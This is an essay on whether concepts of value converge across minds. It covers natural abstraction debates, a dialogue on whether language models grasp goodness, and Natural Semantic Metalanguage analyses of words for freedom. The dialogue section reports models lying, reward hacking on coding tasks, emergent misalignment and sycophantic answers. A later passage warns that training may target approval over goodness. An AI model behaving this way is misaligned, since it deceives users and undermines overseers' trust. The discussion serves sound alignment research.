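In the interview, Wentworth makes the more modest point that people mostly care about abstractions. He cares about his trousers, windows and trees, not about fluctuations in quantum fields. This greatly reduces the number of possible values a learner has to consider. But two people can share the concept of a tree even if one wants to climb trees and the other wants to burn them.

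### Agreement that depends on shared circumstances

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues mainly that when learners agree, they do so almost entirely because they resemble each other. To agree, they need similar senses, surroundings, goals and memory limits. Once we add all these conditions, the claim that a wide variety of minds converge begins to look trivial.

A defender of the hypothesis replied that sufficiently general learners should converge even if their goals and constraints differ, and that if they didn't, this would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. On this view, the two game-playing programs are too narrow to be a fair test. As learners become more capable, differences in their senses should matter less. Humans cannot see infrared light or radio waves, but we formed concepts of both as our abilities grew.

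Biology suggests a position between these two. Sharks and dolphins have very different ancestors but similar bodies, because both have to move quickly through water. Octopuses hunt in the same water but look very different, partly because they have no spine. In the May 2026 post *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, alignment researcher Jan Kulveit argues that concepts follow a similar pattern. Different learners often form the same concepts, but their agreement may depend on similar data, pressures and design, and may disappear when these change.

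Thinking uses energy and memory, so every learner has reason to compress information. A complete physical description of an apple would need about 10^25 numbers, but a few are enough to describe its position and motion. Kulveit therefore expects aliens to have concepts of arithmetic, geometry and some notion of cause. If they were about our size and lived in similar surroundings, he would also expect them to have categories like containers, tools, obstacles and boundaries. He would expect them to have concepts of money, smiles and promises only if they studied Earth.

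An alien with the concepts of obstacles and boundaries has most of what it needs to form the concept of free movement. Political freedom is probably more like money and promises. Joy is harder to classify because Kulveit's list includes smiles but not the feeling behind them.

His main example of fragile agreement comes from programs that classify images. An ordinary classifier and a person will agree about almost any photograph of an apple. But someone can search for the tiny change to the picture that will most increase the classifier's confidence in a different answer. The altered picture still looks like an apple to us, perhaps with a little noise, while the classifier confidently labels it a toaster. The classifier's concept of an apple was never quite the same as ours, but the difference didn't show on ordinary photographs.

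Fort and colleagues, whose work Kulveit describes, trained classifiers on several versions of each image at once, from sharp to very coarse, and required the same answer for every version. These classifiers were much harder to fool, and the changes that did fool them made sense to people. For example, colouring an elephant green and adding spikes made them classify it as a dinosaur. The photographs already contained enough information for humanlike concepts, but a program needed the right design to learn them.

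Kulveit worries that an AI's concept of goodness may be like the ordinary classifier's concept of an apple. It could agree with ours in a very large number of cases but diverge when a powerful system looked for the best possible outcome by that concept. A system with a slightly wrong concept of freedom might measure it by the number of options a person has. That measure works fairly well in ordinary life, but a system that maximised it could give people a vast number of options they don't want.

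Some readers doubted that convergent abstractions differ from natural ones. One comment on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* argued that separate groups of animals evolved wings because physical laws limit how anything can fly, so the repeated evolution of wings and those laws are aspects of the same phenomenon. Another reader argued that the natural abstraction hypothesis already relies only on pressures that nearly all learners share, such as the need to predict well and use few resources.

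These replies work better for apples than for values, which may depend on much narrower pressures. A third reader suggested that human ideas of goodness are adaptations to living as intelligent social primates who cooperate in large groups, mostly with non-relatives. All human cultures might then share these ideas, while intelligent creatures that lived like ants might not. If so, a value concept could be universal among humans without being a natural abstraction.

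Agreement between existing AI systems does not settle the dispute. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026), a theoretical paper, notes that different models which learn similar tasks sometimes converge, but that it is unclear how much. One proposed explanation is that fewer internal arrangements can handle many tasks than can handle one, so more general systems have less room to differ. That would favour Wentworth. But *An Ontology of Representations* suggests instead that current systems converge on the human-scale world as it appears through human instruments and theories. A better test would change the learners' data, design and goals one at a time and check which concepts they still form.

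### Have language models found goodness?

The alignment researcher known as davidad thinks recent language models have grasped a natural abstraction of goodness. Gabriel Alfour thinks no human or machine has discovered one. They argued about it in *Dialogue* (2026), an online conversation they published unedited.

For several years, davidad took AlphaZero as strong evidence that a system can excel at strategy without being any good at morality. He still believes this is possible, but he now thinks the most efficient way for a system to become capable is to learn nearly all human concepts and make them more coherent. He thinks this process produced a real understanding of goodness, not just an imitation of human values, somewhere between OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

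Alfour objected that the models regularly lie to him. Davidad agreed, and compared them to a calculus student who understands differentiation but still makes mistakes in exams. Such a student makes different mistakes from one who has not understood, and is more likely to improve with practice. He blamed much of the lying on reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating in coding tasks, and on the hostile instructions that often precede a user's request. He also cited research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in many others. He took this as evidence that good behaviour can spread in the same way.

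Alfour said that anyone who had discovered goodness should be able to produce practical results, such as saying which constitutions are strictly better than others, or how to deal with abortion and embryo selection. He said that models give contradictory answers to moral questions depending on how people ask. He thought it was easier for them to learn what humans understand by goodness than to learn what goodness is.

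Alfour also distrusted davidad's confidence because it had returned after a year of talking to models about the subject. He argued that long conversations change a person's judgement and that models tend to give answers that suit the user's psychology. Davidad conceded that he would have stayed away from language models if he had cared only about protecting his own judgement.

Davidad suggested that goodness might be like the integral, which is a simple concept even though calculating one can require any of a large number of unrelated tricks. He thought aliens would probably know mostly the same tricks. Alfour replied that if goodness were like this, we would by now have an agreed definition of morality and known solutions to whole classes of moral problems. Davidad offered the rights to life and property, the rule of law and animal welfare as examples of progress, and noted that people could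 find the area of a circle many centuries before anyone formally defined the integral. Alfour answered that the rights to life and property come with so many qualifications that we plainly don't understand them. Davidad expects much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas to disappear by 2032.

Alfour's standard seems too strict. People could tell hot from cold long before anyone could define temperature, so a concept can be natural even if nobody can yet settle the hard cases. But davidad's evidence does not distinguish his view from the alternatives. A model that had read everything humans have written about goodness would give thoughtful answers if goodness were like the outline of Norway, or even if it had learned only one culture's opinions.

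One reader who commented on *Dialogue* suggested testing whether a model repeats local opinion by asking it the same question in different languages. Systematic differences between the answers would suggest that it does. The reader said that earlier versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek gave more moralistic answers about drug use when asked in Russian, but this is only an anecdote about an old model.

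### Representing a value and acting on it

A system could have a perfect concept of goodness and still not be good. Davidad accepts this, but he thinks a system with the concept will be much easier to align.

The mathematics of natural latents doesn't imply that a learner will care about what it represents. The theorems concern the summaries that learners use to make predictions, and people can use predictions for any purpose. For example, a torturer needs an accurate idea of pain in order to inflict it, and a good censor uses an understanding of what people would say if they were free to in order to suppress it.

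*Convergence of abstractions*, a description of a research programme, outlines one way to connect the two. If a system represented human values accurately enough, engineers could build a fairly simple mechanism that used that representation as its target. *Convergence of abstractions* says this is far from a complete plan for safety. One difficulty is choosing the right target, because a system that understands people will represent what is good for them, but also what they call good and what they will reward. These coincide in most of the cases a trainer can check, so training could easily direct the system towards approval by mistake.

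The two programs on the shared board are a small example of complete understanding without shared concern. Each would learn the other's exact goal and use that knowledge to predict which squares it would soon have to repaint, because their goals require opposite colours on 18 of the 36 squares.

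## Semantic primes: a small vocabulary claimed for every language

Human languages offer a partial test of whether different learners form the same concepts, because their speakers have lived in thousands of separate communities but all have human brains and bodies. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka has spent more than fifty years looking for meanings that every language can express. With Cliff Goddard, she developed the *Natural Semantic Metalanguage* (NSM), a theory and method for defining complicated words using a few simple ones. If it succeeds, it could show which parts of the meanings of "freedom" and "joy" are common to all people.

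### From 14 primes to 65

The philosopher Gottfried Leibniz hoped to find an "alphabet of human thoughts", a list of concepts too simple to define, from which people build all their other ideas. Wierzbicka (2021), in *“Semantic Primitives”, fifty years later*, recounts how the Polish linguist Andrzej Bogusławski revived this project in the early 1960s. Wierzbicka's own first list, published in 1972, had 14 members, including I, YOU, WANT, FEEL and SAY, but not GOOD or BAD. Wierzbicka (1977), in *Mental language and semantic primitives*, proposed 13 basic concepts and left out FEEL.

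Wierzbicka moved to Australia in 1973, where colleagues and students tried out the list on Aboriginal languages, Chinese, the West African language Ewe and many others. The total grew to 37 in 1994, 56 in 1996 and 65 in 2014, according to Wierzbicka (2016), in *Two levels of verbal communication, universal and culture-specific*. It has stayed at 65 since then, although MINE has replaced HAVE, and she and Goddard now consider the list complete. These are the current *semantic primes* in English:

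| Group | Primes |
|---|---|
| People and things | I, YOU, SOMEONE, SOMETHING, PEOPLE, BODY |
| Kinds and parts | KIND, HAVE PARTS |
| Picking things out | THIS, THE SAME, OTHER |
| Quantity | ONE, TWO, SOME, ALL, MUCH/MANY, LITTLE/FEW |
| Evaluation | GOOD, BAD |
| Size | BIG, SMALL |
| Mental life | WANT, DON'T WANT, FEEL, THINK, KNOW, SEE, HEAR |
| Speech | SAY, WORDS, TRUE |
| Actions and events | DO, HAPPEN, MOVE |
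| Being and possession | BE (SOMEWHERE), THERE IS, BE (SOMEONE/SOMETHING), MINE |
| Life and death | LIVE, DIE |
| Time | NOW, BEFORE, AFTER, WHEN/TIME, MOMENT, FOR SOME TIME, A SHORT TIME, A LONG TIME |
| Space | WHERE/PLACE, HERE, ABOVE, BELOW, NEAR, FAR, INSIDE, SIDE, TOUCH |
| Logic | NOT, IF, CAN, MAYBE, BECAUSE |
| Degree | VERY, MORE |
| Similarity | LIKE |

Freedom and joy are not on the list, nor is any other political idea or particular emotion. Definitions of value words mostly use nine of the primes: GOOD, BAD, WANT, DON'T WANT, FEEL, CAN, DO, PEOPLE and BECAUSE. Definitions of words for freedom mainly use CAN, DO and WANT, while those for joy use FEEL and GOOD.

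### What makes a meaning a prime

Goddard (2002), in *The Search for the Shared Semantic Core of All Languages*, claims that nobody can define a semantic prime in simpler words without circularity, and that every language can express every prime.

Goddard's discussion of GOOD illustrates how he argues for the first claim. He rejects defining "this is good" as "people want this" because when we call something good, we present this as a fact about the thing, not as anybody's desire. The definition also fails in other sentences, since "Maria said something good about Tom" doesn't mean that she said something about Tom that people want. "Not bad" fails too, because a meal can be neither good nor bad. Goddard admits that failed attempts like these never prove that a definition is impossible, so every prime remains provisional.

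If GOOD is indefinable but universal, speakers of every language already have the one evaluative idea that Elstein and Hurka's analysis of "just" requires.

To test the second claim, a linguist looks for a way to say test sentences such as "When this happened, I felt something good" in each language. The website NSM Approach lists 150 sentences for this purpose. Looking up "feel" or "move" in a dictionary is not enough, because ordinary words have several meanings. "Move" expresses a prime in "I can't move" but not in "Her words moved me". A prime does not need its own word. Yankunytjatjara, an Australian language, expresses BECAUSE with a suffix, and English uses a phrase for A LONG TIME, while Malay has the single word *lama*.

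The first large collection of these studies appeared in 1994, and French was the only European language in it. The linguists found nearly all the proposed primes in nearly all the languages. They had little trouble finding a word for GOOD, which is *baik* in Malay, *nyó* in Ewe and *ii* in Japanese. So speakers of all these languages can call something good, though they may disagree about which things are good.

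Goddard acknowledges the procedure is a compromise. Ideally, linguists would work out the indefinable words of each language separately and then compare the results. Nobody has had the time, so they take a list based on English and other European languages and look for matches. This method can show that a language lacks one of the listed meanings, but it could easily miss an indefinable meaning that English lacks. The linguist Nicholas Evans thinks the Australian language Dalabon has such a meaning, though Wierzbicka and Goddard reject his analysis.

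### How to define "envious"

Linguists who use NSM call a definition written in primes an *explication*. Goddard gives one for "envious".

A linguist begins by collecting sentences that use the word in the same sense, such as "Ben felt envious when his brother got the job". The linguist then writes a first draft, such as "Ben felt something bad because something good happened to someone else".

The linguist then substitutes the draft for the word in each sentence. This draft works for Ben, but it also fits a man who feels bad when a politician he dislikes wins an election. That man isn't envious, because he never wanted to win one. Goddard's version excludes him because it requires an envious person to think about someone else that "something good happened to this person" and "it didn't happen to me", consider this bad, and want similar things for himself. He only has to think the good thing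 happened, so Ben can still envy his brother if the news about the job was false.

The linguist also checks entailments, or what must be true if the word applies. "Ben felt envious, but he didn't want anything like that for himself" sounds contradictory, and it is contradictory under Goddard's definition. If the definition still fits every test sentence after the linguist deletes a line from it, that line wasn't needed.

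Finally, the linguist tries to translate the definition into other languages. To translate the definition of "envious", a language needs a way to say that something good happened to someone. Yolngu Matha, another Australian language, has an ordinary sentence for "Something good happened to me". The verb in that sentence also means "appear" in one dialect and "arrive" in another. Goddard argues that it must have a separate sense, HAPPEN, because "something good" is too abstract to literally appear or arrive.

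Some words would need very long definitions if linguists used only primes, so they also allow *semantic molecules*, which are more complex meanings that work as single units inside a definition. A definition of "knife", for example, might use "cut" and "sharp". Each molecule should have its own definition in primes and be simpler than the word it helps to define. Wierzbicka thinks that a few dozen molecules, such as "child", "water" and "fire", occur in all or nearly all languages. Others, including "money", "paper" and "God", belong to particular cultures. A definition of "freedom of the press" would presumably need some of these culture-specific molecules, so an outsider would first have to learn about newspapers and governments.

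### Languages that seem to lack a prime

One clear counterexample would be enough to refute the claim that a prime is universal, and several linguists believe they have found one.

In *Cultural Constraints on Pirahã Grammar*, Everett (2005) reports that Pirahã, an Amazonian language he had studied for nearly three decades, has no word for ALL. The closest candidate is *báaiso*, which seems to mean "whole". He gives the example of a speaker who predicts that a foreigner will buy the whole skin of an anaconda. Someone then cuts off a piece, and the foreigner buys the rest. A Pirahã speaker can still say that the foreigner bought the *báaiso* skin, even though everyone saw the piece being cut off. Everett thinks an English speaker who said "whole" here would be lying.

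Wierzbicka replied that Everett was unwilling to recognise that one Pirahã word can have several meanings. Everett's example shows that *báaiso* has a looser use than "whole", but it doesn't rule out a stricter sense elsewhere. Everett doesn't claim that the Pirahã cannot think in general terms, and he recommends experiments to find out. ALL matters less for joy and freedom than some other primes do, but if even one language lacks it, the full list is not universal.

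Yukatek Maya provides evidence about thought as well as words. In *Event order in language and cognition*, Bohnemeyer argues that this language has no words for BEFORE and AFTER. It has a connecting word, *káa*, which can link two completed events. When listeners hear that Pedro wrote a letter *káa* he smoked a cigarette, they assume that he smoked afterwards. When Pedro wrote the letter and Juan smoked the cigarette, four of the five speakers Bohnemeyer asked assumed that both happened at the same time. The order seems to come from what listeners infer, not from the meaning of *káa*.

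Bohnemeyer then tested whether Yukatek speakers could communicate the order of events anyway. He made 28 pairs of short videos that showed the same events in different orders. In one pair, someone writes a letter and then plays with a ball, and a second person comes in and inflates a balloon until it bursts. The second person enters during the letter-writing in one video and during the ball-playing in the other. One participant saw a single video from each pair. A partner saw both and had to ask a yes-or-no question to find out which one the first participant had seen. Five pairs of Yukatek speakers and five pairs of German speakers took part. The German speakers expressed the order in 92% of their references to the events, sometimes with "before" or "after" but more often with phrases like "when the letter was already finished". The Yukatek speakers did so in about 1% of theirs, but made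 about as many errors, 19 compared with the German speakers' 20.

Bohnemeyer, in *Temporal anaphora in a tenseless language*, still maintains that Yukatek has no words for BEFORE and AFTER, while Goddard has defended both as universal. Even if Bohnemeyer is right, his experiment is good evidence that Yukatek speakers have the concepts. The linguist Ken Hale took a similar position on primes in general. He accepted almost without reservation that all humans share a set of basic concepts, but doubted that every language has words for them. Wierzbicka insists on words because people from different cultures cannot discuss a code of global ethics unless they can express its ideas. But Hale's weaker claim might be enough for the question of what humans have in common.

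Disputes about WANT and FEEL matter more for value words. Olesya Khanina has argued that some languages, including Spanish, have no word for WANT. The usual Spanish verb, *querer*, can also mean "love". Goddard shows how an NSM linguist would deal with a similar verb in Yankunytjatjara. It means WANT when used with another verb, as in "want to do", and "be fond of" when its object is a person. The second meaning can be defined using the first: someone who is fond of a person wants to do good things for them. So WANT can be the basic sense even though the verb has another use.

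Doubts about FEEL are harder to dismiss. George van Driem claimed that Nepali has no word for it, and Goddard replied. Lillian Brise raised doubts in 2017 after a careful study of Igala, a language of Nigeria. In 2021 Wierzbicka acknowledged that no one had yet published a full answer to Brise's objections. If Igala lacks FEEL, a definition of joy that uses FEEL can't be translated exactly into Igala, although Igala speakers could still have feelings and think about them.

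### Can one word always be made to fit?

Wierzbicka and Goddard often answer these objections by saying that a single word expresses two primes. Griffith University's *Chart of NSM Semantic Primes* (2017) lists FEEL and HEAR as one pair that can share a word. Critics suspect this makes the theory impossible to refute, because whenever a language lacks a separate word for a prime, the theory's defenders can assign the missing meaning to another word.

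Goddard answers that linguists must find evidence for the extra meaning within the language itself. In Samoan, *fai* can mean either SAY or DO, but its subject takes a different grammatical form in each case. Kalam, a language of Papua New Guinea, uses one verb for DO, HAPPEN and FEEL. When the verb means FEEL, the word for the person feeling takes the form normally used for an object, so "I feel good" is roughly "me good feel". Requiring such evidence would prevent linguists from reading FEEL into any word they choose.

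Still, a difference in grammar does not prove a difference in meaning, because one broad meaning might produce different effects in different sentences. Bunuba, spoken in north-western Australia, has a verb that can correspond to SAY, DO, THINK, FEEL or HAPPEN. Alan Rumsey treats it as having a single meaning, at least across SAY and DO. Emily Knight thinks the meanings are separate, and asked Bunuba speakers how they would say "I know what you said, but what are you thinking?" They added a word for "mouth" or "words" for saying, and a word for "head" for thinking. Her result shows convincingly that they can tell speaking from thinking, but the distinction might come from the added words rather than the verb.

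Parts of the body have caused even more difficulty. Several languages have no separate word for PART, and Wierzbicka argues that their word for "thing" can express it, as in "the liver is a thing of the body". Hale pointed out that speakers of Miskitu, a language of Nicaragua, can also call an intestinal worm a thing of the stomach. Wierzbicka now suggests starting from the whole, by saying that people's bodies have many "things" and the liver is one of them, so she has renamed the prime HAVE PARTS. This seems to exclude the worm, but a theory becomes hard to test if researchers can change both what they count as a translation and what they are trying to translate.

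### When is a definition correct?

Even if all 65 primes exist in every language, linguists still need to know whether a particular definition is right. A common complaint about NSM, associated with the linguists Lisa Matthewson and Nick Riemer among others, is that there are no agreed criteria for deciding this.

A friend who says "I'm so envious!" on hearing about someone's holiday may feel nothing bad at all. One linguist could conclude that Goddard's definition is wrong, while another could call the remark an exaggeration or a second sense of the word. Substitution alone won't settle this, because the two linguists disagree about which sentences the definition has to fit.

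Definitions also change. In 1992 Wierzbicka defined the English word "mind" in three short lines, as an invisible part of a person that makes thinking and knowing possible. Her 2014 version is more than twice as long and describes something happening in this part when the person thinks. She regards this as progress in the method. The list of primes has changed too. In 1972 she defined "not" using DON'T WANT and "if" using IMAGINE, but "not" and "if" now count as indefinable.

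Goddard replies that NSM definitions are easier to test than their rivals because they use plain words that native speakers can judge. Most people would find it much harder to check an explanation of envy in terms of "negative affect" and "social comparison". Wierzbicka adds that critics often dispute the need for her standards instead of showing that a definition fails to meet them. The psychologist Asifa Majid, for instance, observed that only NSM researchers insist on one of their main requirements. In these replies, Goddard and Wierzbicka give good reasons to prefer plain words, but they don't explain how to choose between two plain definitions that both fit most uses.

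### Using language models to write and test definitions

Experts can take weeks or months to write one explication. In *Towards Universal Semantics with Large Language Models*, Baartmans, Raffel and colleagues (2025) tried to automate both the writing and the testing.

Their *legality score* measures how closely a definition keeps to the primes. They count the primes and the molecules, leaving out common grammatical words such as "the", which count as neither:

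Legality = 10 × (primes − molecules) / total words

A definition made entirely of primes scores 10. The calculation counts words without checking their meanings, so "move" would presumably count as a prime even in "Her words moved me".

A second score imitates the substitution test. Baartmans and colleagues hide a word in a passage that leaves several possibilities open, and ask a language model to guess it. They then provide the definition and ask again. If w is the hidden word, x the passage and e the explication, the improvement is:

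Gain = log p(w | x, e) − log p(w | x)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the correct word. A good definition of "cry" should make p much higher. The researchers also delete the last two lines of the definition, one at a time. If deleting a line doesn't lower p, that line was unnecessary. Next they delete sentences from the passage. If removing "She was feeling very sad" lowers p, the definition probably failed to mention sadness. They average the results over several passages and three models, with a maximum of 40 points for any one test.

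Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote more than 440,000 candidate definitions, and the researchers used the scores to select about 44,000. They trained two small models, called DeepNSM, on most of these and tested them on 149 new words. The larger one scored 24.6 out of 100 overall, and primes made up 64% of the words in its definitions. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much larger model that is now far behind the best, scored 22.9. The researchers also ranked definitions without knowing which model had written them. They put a definition from one of the two DeepNSM models first 46% of the time and one from GPT-4o first 28% of the time.

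Ordinary dictionary definitions scored only 13.4 overall, mainly because they contain few primes. But they did better on the substitution test, with 12.1 points against 7.3 for the larger DeepNSM model. Baartmans and colleagues call this misleading, partly because some dictionary definitions contain the word they define. But only 10% of them did, and even if all of those had scored the maximum of 40, the rest would have averaged about 9, which is still above 7.3. Dictionary definitions therefore seem to identify words better for readers who already know English, as these models do, though primes should work better for readers who don't.

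To look for that advantage, the researchers used Google Translate to put definitions into five languages with relatively little digital text, and then back into English. They compared the result with the original using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many words and short phrases match:

| Language | Dictionary definitions | Untrained small model | Larger DeepNSM model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alur | 22.9 | 29.0 | 37.0 |
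| Kinyarwanda | 35.1 | 45.0 | 55.6 |
| Dzongkha | 19.6 | 21.0 | 23.3 |
| Dinka | 24.4 | 25.8 | 32.4 |
| Abkhaz | 26.9 | 25.2 | 33.2 |

The DeepNSM definitions survived translation better in every language, and a separate measure of similarity in meaning gave the same result. The middle column suggests that primes are only part of the reason. It shows the results for a small Llama model that had no special training in NSM and used primes for only 29% of its words. Its definitions still did better than the dictionary's in four of the five languages, perhaps because they were simple and repetitive. No speaker of Dinka or Alur read the translations, so the test could have missed errors. For example, a program might turn "feel" into the wrong Dinka word and then turn that word back into "feel".

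The use of models as judges also limits the other results. All three judges were trained on human text, most of it probably English, so they could recognise a word from hints that would mean nothing to an outsider. They also helped select the definitions used to train DeepNSM, so its high score may partly reflect a fit to these particular judges, although the human ranking suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Baartmans and colleagues advise checking any model-written definition before relying on it.

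### A vocabulary for humans

If the claim about semantic primes is right, people in every culture can talk about wanting, feeling, and what is good or bad, and can use these ideas to explain their more complicated values to one another. Wierzbicka believes, for example, that "fairness" is a product of English-speaking culture. German speakers still borrowed the word "fair" and learned the concept with it. She thinks they could do so because they already had the simpler concepts that make it up.

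She argues by the same reasoning that nobody can borrow a prime, because a learner would have nothing simpler to build it from. In her view, humans don't need to borrow primes, since they have them before they have words. She interprets babies' faces and gestures as already expressing messages like "I feel something good" and "I want this".

A mind without human culture might not start with all the semantic primes. Minsky expected intelligent aliens to have goals and some idea of causes, so they might well have something like WANT and BECAUSE. But a mind that had never felt anything would have trouble with the first line of Goddard's definition of "envious", which says that the person felt something bad. If Wierzbicka is right, no definition could give it the concept FEEL. Her argument leaves open whether it could acquire FEEL another way, such as by studying how people use the word.

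## Freedom and joy compared across languages

Freedom and joy are not semantic primes, so linguists who use NSM have to define the words for them. Any lines shared by the definitions from many languages would be good candidates for the culture-independent core of each concept. In *Understanding Cultures through Their Key Words*, Wierzbicka (1997) compared definitions of the Latin, English, Russian and Polish words for freedom. She concluded that freedom is not a universal human ideal, or even a common European one. But she thought the European words belonged to one family, built around the idea that people are better off when they can act as they wish.

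### Six European words for freedom

In Rome, *libertas* was the condition of anyone who was not a slave. Wierzbicka defines it as being able to think "when I do something I do it because I want to do it", and not because someone else says I must, and adds only that this is good for the person. Libertas was compatible with rules. Cicero described it as the power to live as you want, but he also wrote that it consists in laws, and he used the word for the Greeks' right to settle matters under their own laws.

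The modern English word *freedom* is more about options. Free people can think "if I want to do something I can do it", and that they don't have to do what they don't want to do. Nobody else can forbid or compel them just by wanting to. The definition ends with the judgements that this is good for the person and that it is bad if anyone cannot think the same. The second judgement separates *freedom* from the Latin *libertas*, which a Roman could value for himself without thinking his slaves should have it too.

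Wierzbicka's main evidence for this definition is the word "from". English speakers talk about freedom from persecution or interruption, but she thinks they would not talk about freedom from illness. Other people persecute and interrupt us, while illness usually just happens. On this reading, Franklin Roosevelt's promise of "freedom from want" implied that society imposes poverty on the poor. Latin speakers could not combine libertas with "from" in this way.

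"Freedom" once had a simpler meaning. In 1633 an English bishop wrote that Alexander of Macedon would rule "with great freedom and absoluteness". Nobody could interfere with Alexander, and the bishop meant that he could ignore what other people wanted. In an old version of a story by Bede, a blind woman whose maids had brought her to a shrine is cured and goes home "free" on her own feet. Wierzbicka therefore defines the older noun without mentioning other people. It means that I can do what I want and don't have to think that I can't.

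*Liberty* used to mean doing what one wanted without worrying that someone might object, a sense that survives when we "take the liberty" of doing something. Wierzbicka found roughly 100 uses of the word per million words in Shakespeare, but only 10 per million in a modern collection of texts, and more than half of those were names like the Statue of Liberty. She defines today's "liberty" as a political ideal in which everyone can do what they want to do because they think it is good, nobody can stop them merely by not wanting them to do it, and everyone agrees that this is good.

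The Russian word *svoboda* suggests the loosening of something tight. Tolstoy describes a pupil who knows his subject and answers the teacher with *svoboda*, where an English translator has to write "ease". Wierzbicka defines *svoboda* as a state in which a person can do what they want, doesn't have to think that other people's words or actions prevent them from doing it their way, and feels something good because of this. None of her definitions of the Latin and English words mentions a feeling. She considers a theory that traces the Russian idea to the swaddling of babies, but thinks centuries of arbitrary rule explain it better.

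Russian also has *volja*, which can mean "will" as well as freedom. Its definition includes the line "if I want to go somewhere, I can go there". Russian serfs could not go where they wanted. Under Peter the Great, a peasant needed written permission to leave the squire's estate, and an official had to countersign it for travel more than twenty miles outside his district. The émigré writer Georgy Fedotov thought that *svoboda* required respect for other people's *svoboda*, while *volja* was always for oneself, so a tyrant could have as much of it as a brigand. In Soviet times, *volja* came to mean life outside the prison camps. Wierzbicka defines this later sense separately, and her definition includes the thought that one is not like some other people, who can't do these things.

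Polish *wolność* is a more solemn word. In a popular song about the Polish soldiers who died at Monte Cassino in the Second World War, *wolność* is measured by the crosses on their graves. Its definition repeats the lines about acting because I want to and not because someone orders me, but it begins with what everyone wants to be able to think, and adds that it is very good if people in a country can think this and very bad if they can't. Poles use *swoboda* for less important freedoms. In one Polish verse, a young dog bites at his ropes and demands his *swoboda*, and Wierzbicka says *wolność* could not be used there.

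### What the definitions have in common

The main components of these definitions, in shortened form, are:

| Word | What I can do | Other people | Judgement or feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *libertas* | I act because I want to | Nobody orders me to act | Good for me |
| *freedom*, older | I can do what I want | Not mentioned | None |
| *freedom*, modern | I can do what I want, and refuse what I don't want | Nobody can forbid or compel me | Good for me, and bad if anyone lacks it |
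| *liberty*, older | I can do what I want | I needn't worry that someone objects | None |
| *liberty*, current | I can do what I want to do because I think it is good | Nobody can forbid me | Everyone thinks it is good |
| *svoboda* | I can do what I want | Nobody's words or actions cramp me | I feel something good |
| *volja*, older | I can do what I want and go where I want | Nobody can forbid me | Good for me |
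| *volja*, Soviet era | I can do what I want and go where I want | Someone stops other people doing so | Good for me |
| *wolność* | I act because I want to | Nobody orders me to act | Very good for people in a country |

Every definition connects what a person does with what that person wants, and all but one mention other people who might get in the way. Four elements each appear in only one definition: the right to refuse in modern "freedom", the pleasant feeling in svoboda, travel in volja, and the country in wolność.

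However, no single line appears in all nine definitions. "I can do what I want" and "I act because I want to" are not always both true, though they may sound equivalent. John Locke imagined a man who is carried, asleep, into a room with someone he longs to talk to, and then locked in. He wakes up delighted and stays because he wants to, but he could not leave if he tried. He meets the Latin and Polish conditions but not the English one. The definitions therefore share a theme but vary in how they express it, and a learner would still have to find out which variation a speaker had in mind.

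Stating this theme in primes does not show that it is universal, because a linguist could also define chivalry in primes with a long enough definition. Better evidence would be that people with separate histories have formed and used the idea.

### Are the differences real?

Wierzbicka's definitions depend heavily on her judgement of which phrases sound wrong. She says, for example, that English speakers cannot talk of exercising freedom, and would hardly talk of giving it to someone, because this would make the free person too dependent on the giver. But people often write that citizens exercised their freedom of speech, or that a master gave a slave his freedom. These phrases weaken the contrast she draws with libertas and svoboda, which people can give.

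How much the Polish and English words differ also depends partly on how the analyst divides them into senses. The large Polish dictionary that Wierzbicka cites lists two meanings of wolność, national independence and the personal possibility of unrestricted action. She treats them as one, partly because the word keeps its lofty tone in both uses. A linguist who followed the dictionary could define the personal sense in a way that looked much more like "freedom".

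Wierzbicka grew up speaking Polish, and she opens her discussion of wolność by quoting a thirteen-year-old bilingual who said it means something "much more important" than "freedom". A native speaker is likely to notice shades of meaning in her own language that she would miss in Latin. Wierzbicka admits that parts of her definition of the older "freedom" are speculative. According to NSM Approach, the linguist Bert Peeters, who also works with NSM, suggested several improvements to the book's definitions in a 2000 review.

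These objections affect the finer contrasts more than the common theme. Mayla Choesna's 2017 thesis on English nouns, which NSM Approach also summarises, found the line "if I want to do something, I can do it" in a group of nouns that includes "liberty", "leeway" and "carte blanche". Nouns such as "immunity" and "exemption" instead suggest that I don't have to do something that many people have to do. But Choesna used the same method, so the agreement is not fully independent evidence.

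### Chinese, Japanese and smaller languages

In the nineteenth century, Japanese translators chose *jiyū*, an old word of Chinese origin, to translate "liberty". Its two characters, read *ziyou* in Chinese, mean roughly "following oneself". The psychiatrist Takeo Doi, whom Wierzbicka quotes, observed that the word often had a critical tone in old Chinese and Japanese documents. After the Meiji Restoration of 1868 it also acquired the favourable Western sense, and Doi thought this had left it ambiguous.

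The early Chinese ballad *Southeast Flies the Peacock* uses ziyou critically. When a son resists his mother's demand that he send his wife away, she asks how he dares to have his own way, or ziyou. Even in 1903, Yan Fu did not use ziyou in the title of his Chinese translation of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, choosing instead a title about the boundary between the rights of the group and those of the individual. Nakamura Masanao had put jiyū in the title of his Japanese translation about thirty years earlier.

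The translators could use ziyou because it already had the descriptive part of the European theme. Someone with ziyou did what he wanted, whatever others wished. But the word did not reliably imply that this was good. An outsider who learned it from the mother in the ballad would fully understand "doing as one likes" and think it a fault. This is some evidence that people can separate the description in a thick concept from the evaluation, at least in this case.

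The mother's disapproval also doesn't show that everyone in her culture agreed with her. Her son wanted his own way badly enough to defy her, and the ballad treats the couple with sympathy. Criticism of people who do as they like tends to come from those they are supposed to obey, whose views are often the ones written down.

Wierzbicka even suggests that the ideal of freedom is alien to Japanese culture, which values *amae*, a loving dependence on others. She quotes Merry White, who describes Japanese freedom as doing as one likes within a relationship with someone indulgent. Peter Dale has disputed parts of Doi's account, though Wierzbicka thinks its main point about jiyū still holds. "Alien" seems too strong, because people can learn to value an idea even if their word for it once had a negative sense. Within a few years of the first translations, Japanese campaigners for an elected parliament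 were calling themselves the Freedom and People's Rights Movement, with jiyū in the name.

Wierzbicka also says that Australian Aboriginal languages appear to have no words even remotely like "freedom". She suggests that traditional Aboriginal life lacked the conflicts that led Europeans to put the ideal into words. But she names no language and gives no examples, so her claim is a hypothesis for specialists to check.

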